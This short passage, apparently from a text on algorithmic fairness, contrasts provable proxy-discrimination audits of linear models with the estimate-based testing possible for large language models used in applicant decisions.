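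Small models are easier to check for proxies. For a linear model, Yeom and colleagues' search can prove that no combination of terms exceeds the auditor's limits for association and influence. For a large language model, an auditor can only estimate how often changing an applicant's name or college changes the decision, and the estimate applies only to the model version, prompt and kinds of applications tested.
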